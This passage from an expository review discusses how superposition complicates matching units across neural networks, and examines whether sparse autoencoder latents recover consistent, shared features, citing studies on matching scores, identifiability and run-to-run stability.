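No unit in A has the same tuning curve as a unit in B. The most similar pair, A's unit 1 and B's unit 2, has a correlation of 0.82. Pairing them means also pairing the remaining two units, which have a correlation of −0.82, so the one-to-one matching score is 0. Matching the three recovered features instead would give a score of 1.

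The networks aren't rotated copies of each other either. The vertical and horizontal bars are 2 apart in A but 1.41 apart in B, and the RSA score is 0.56.

This kind of storage works only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. A picture with both a vertical and a horizontal bar would leave A's unit 1 at zero, as a blank screen does. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, it stored only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

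### Separating the features before matching

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, studied how superposition affects unit matching. They assume that two networks mix the same features in different ways:

Y_a = Z A_a and Y_b = Z A_b

Z contains the strength of every feature for every stimulus, and each column of A_a or A_b contains one unit's weights on the features. If the features are uncorrelated and the columns have length 1, the entries of A_aᵀA_b are the correlations between one network's units and the other's. The matching score then depends only on how the networks mix their features.

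A unit that represents one feature correlates at 1/√n with a unit that mixes that feature equally with n − 1 others, or 0.58 when n is 3. If one network's units mix features (1,2), (3,4) and so on, and the other's mix (2,3), (4,5) and so on, even the best pairs of units correlate at only 0.5.

To undo the mixing, Longon and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that learns to reconstruct another network's activity x from a longer list of numbers z, its latents, most of which are zero:

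z = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each latent's column in the decoder matrix W_dec is a direction in activation space, and the latent's value determines how much of that direction is added to the reconstruction x̂. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one feature.

Longon and colleagues first trained pairs of toy networks from different starting weights to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 units. The two networks in a pair mixed their shared features differently, and almost no unit's mixture correlated above 0.5 with that of any unit in the other network. Replacing the units with SAE latents sharply raised the soft matching score for networks with 16 or 32 units but lowered it for those with 8, perhaps because the two networks in those pairs shared few features.

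Longon and colleagues then compared pairs of ResNet50 networks and pairs of ViT-B/16 vision transformers, trained on ImageNet from different starting weights. In ResNet50, using SAE latents lowered the soft matching score in a middle layer but raised it in a deep one. In the vision transformers, using latents raised the score in both layers tested, and by more in the deeper one. They show these changes in charts but don't state their size. They suggest that ResNet50's middle layer has little superposition, so the SAEs' reconstruction errors lower the score there more than undoing superposition raises it.

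### What else could raise the score?

SAE latents are sparser and more numerous than units, but neither property should raise the score much by itself. Unrelated sparse responses have correlations near zero, and extra latents without counterparts lower a soft matching score.

As a control, Longon and colleagues replaced one network's SAE with an SAE of the same design with random weights. This control is fairly weak because an untrained SAE hasn't adapted to the activity at all. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a stricter control, which freezes either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trains the rest. If such SAEs raised the matching score as much as ordinary ones, the learned directions couldn't explain the gain.

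The vision transformer result may not involve superposition. Longon and colleagues recorded the output of the MLP blocks, which goes into the residual stream. Units there could match badly because of an arbitrary rotation, even if the network had no more features than units.

An SAE's encoder and decoder can compensate for any rotation of the network without changing the latents or the size of the reconstruction error. A match between two networks' latents therefore shows that similar sparse features can be extracted from both, but not that the networks share native axes.

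Longon and colleagues used ridge regression instead of soft matching to compare the networks with brains, because there is too little fMRI data to train a good SAE on voxels. In the person whose results they report in detail, replacing units with latents improved predictions of responses in the high-level ventral stream by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the vision transformer. Three other people showed similar patterns. But the latents are nonlinear functions of the units, so they can provide the regression with signals that no weighted sum of units contains. The improvement is evidence that the latents help predict voxel responses, but it doesn't show that any latent has the same tuning as a voxel.

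### When does sparsity determine the axes?

Like the component methods used on fMRI data, an SAE needs a further assumption to choose one set of axes from the many that fit equally well. That assumption is sparsity, but whether sparsity narrows the choice to a single set depends on the features.

*Position* (2025), which argues that interpretability research should prioritize consistent features, gives a condition based on the spark of a dictionary (the full set of feature directions). The spark is the smallest number of these directions that are linearly dependent. If each input contains at most k features and the spark is greater than 2k, only one combination of k or fewer features can produce a given response. Network A does not meet this condition even for k = 1, because its vertical and horizontal directions are opposites, so its spark is 2. Its response to a vertical bar could equally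 represent a negative amount of horizontal bar. Requiring the latents to be non-negative, as many SAEs do, removes this ambiguity.

That condition applies when the directions are already known. To find the directions, an SAE also needs features that occur in varied combinations. If trees and sidewalks always appeared together, one latent for the pair would work as well as two separate latents.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves a stronger result for networks whose activity is an exact sparse combination of features. If the features occur in rich enough combinations and their directions are sufficiently distinct, no other suitable dictionary can reproduce the activity exactly with fewer features per input. A dictionary with fewer directions must use at least twice as many features for some inputs. The theorem doesn't rule out exact dictionaries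 with extra directions, which is a practical problem because researchers don't know how many features a network has.

Real SAEs may also fail to find the best dictionary even if it is unique. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the usual encoder is nearly linear, and so probably too simple to find the best sparse code. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that SAEs fully recover the underlying features in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost every input has at most one active feature.

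### Do repeated runs find the same features?

The most direct check is to train several SAEs on the same network's activity, changing only their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this and paired the latents one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of latents were shared between two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, an average of about 35% of each SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the others.

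Each comparison used only one network, so these disagreements can't come from differences between networks. They limit what SAEs can reveal about two networks, because a latent with no counterpart in the other network might also lack one in a second SAE trained on its own network. Longon and colleagues' scores would be easier to interpret alongside the score for two SAEs trained on the same network.

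Agreement depends heavily on the SAE. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with more latents and more overlap with longer training. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained an SAE with only 15 latents five times and found that 93.3% of the latents matched on average. SAEs that reconstruct activity well can still disagree. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2B reconstructed activity almost as well after training on 50 million tokens as after 500 million, but only 29% of the features learned from 50 million tokens strictly matched those learned from 500 million.

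Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found more encouraging results. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They removed more unstable features because those are active less often.

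Together, the unstable features spanned similar subspaces in every run, so they weren't just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single two-dimensional plane. SAEs reliably recovered the other 80, but the latents they learned for the plane differed from run to run. Li and colleagues found something similar for small groups of units in image classifiers. Switching from units to SAE latents therefore doesn't completely remove the problem of arbitrary axes.

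Stability is a better test of an SAE than whether people or language models can describe its latents. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that SAEs fitted to transformers with random weights often got similar interpretability scores to SAEs fitted to trained transformers. In Gerasimov and colleagues' study, by contrast, the share of stable features fell sharply when GPT-2 had random weights.

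Some features also reappear after larger changes, such as to the SAE's size or training text. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of increasing size on two text-embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components. This is good evidence that sparsity finds some axes that don't depend on the details of training, although each comparison involved only one embedding model.

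### Shared directions without shared units

Superposition suggests a position between the convergent and arbitrary basis hypotheses. Two networks may each have a direction for the same feature, without those directions lining up with matching units. The angles between feature directions may also differ from one network to the other, as they do in networks A and B, so that no rotation aligns the networks.

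Superposition would affect measures that ignore rotation as well as unit matching. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) calculated two such measures, RSA and CKA, for two networks that store the same n features in m units using independent random weights. When m is much smaller than n, both scores are roughly m/n, so two networks with 100 units and the same 1,000 features would score only about 0.1. In simulations, pairs of networks with identical features sometimes scored lower than less compressed pairs that shared only some of their features. Real networks may be less affected, because training could make them arrange their features similarly.

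Studies that look for shared directions in real networks often use methods that encourage sharing. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one set of 6,144 latents to reconstruct the activity of three vision models from the activity of any one of them. More than 1,000 latents were active about equally often in all three. But the training rewarded latents that worked for every model, and only 23% to 38% of the latents had a match in an SAE trained separately on one of the models, even with a looser cosine threshold of 0.5. Liu and colleagues also trained their SAEs jointly when they compared the vision models DINO and CLIP. Both studies show that models can use a common set of features, but not that separate analyses would find the same set.

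Another approach is to transfer an SAE from one network to another. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, reports that an SAE trained on one copy of Pythia-70m reconstructed another copy's residual stream worse than a constant would. After a fitted rotation, the SAE worked nearly as well as it did on its own model. The experiment covers only small models. It also supports the arbitrary basis hypothesis at least as much as it supports shared feature directions, because if a rotation makes two networks' activity nearly identical, any dictionary that works for one will work for the other after that rotation, whether or not its directions are special.

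Longon and colleagues trained their SAEs separately, so the higher score in ResNet50's deep layer is the better evidence for shared directions, though it comes from only one layer of one pair of convolutional networks.

Networks that share feature directions can also share units. Longon and colleagues point out that networks might converge on similar superposition arrangements, so a unit that mixes three unrelated features could recur in every network. The rotation tests on convolutional networks would detect such a unit, even though an SAE would split it into three latents. Comparing single units therefore tests something different from comparing SAE latents. Both comparisons are worth making, since units matched better than latents in ResNet50's middle layer.
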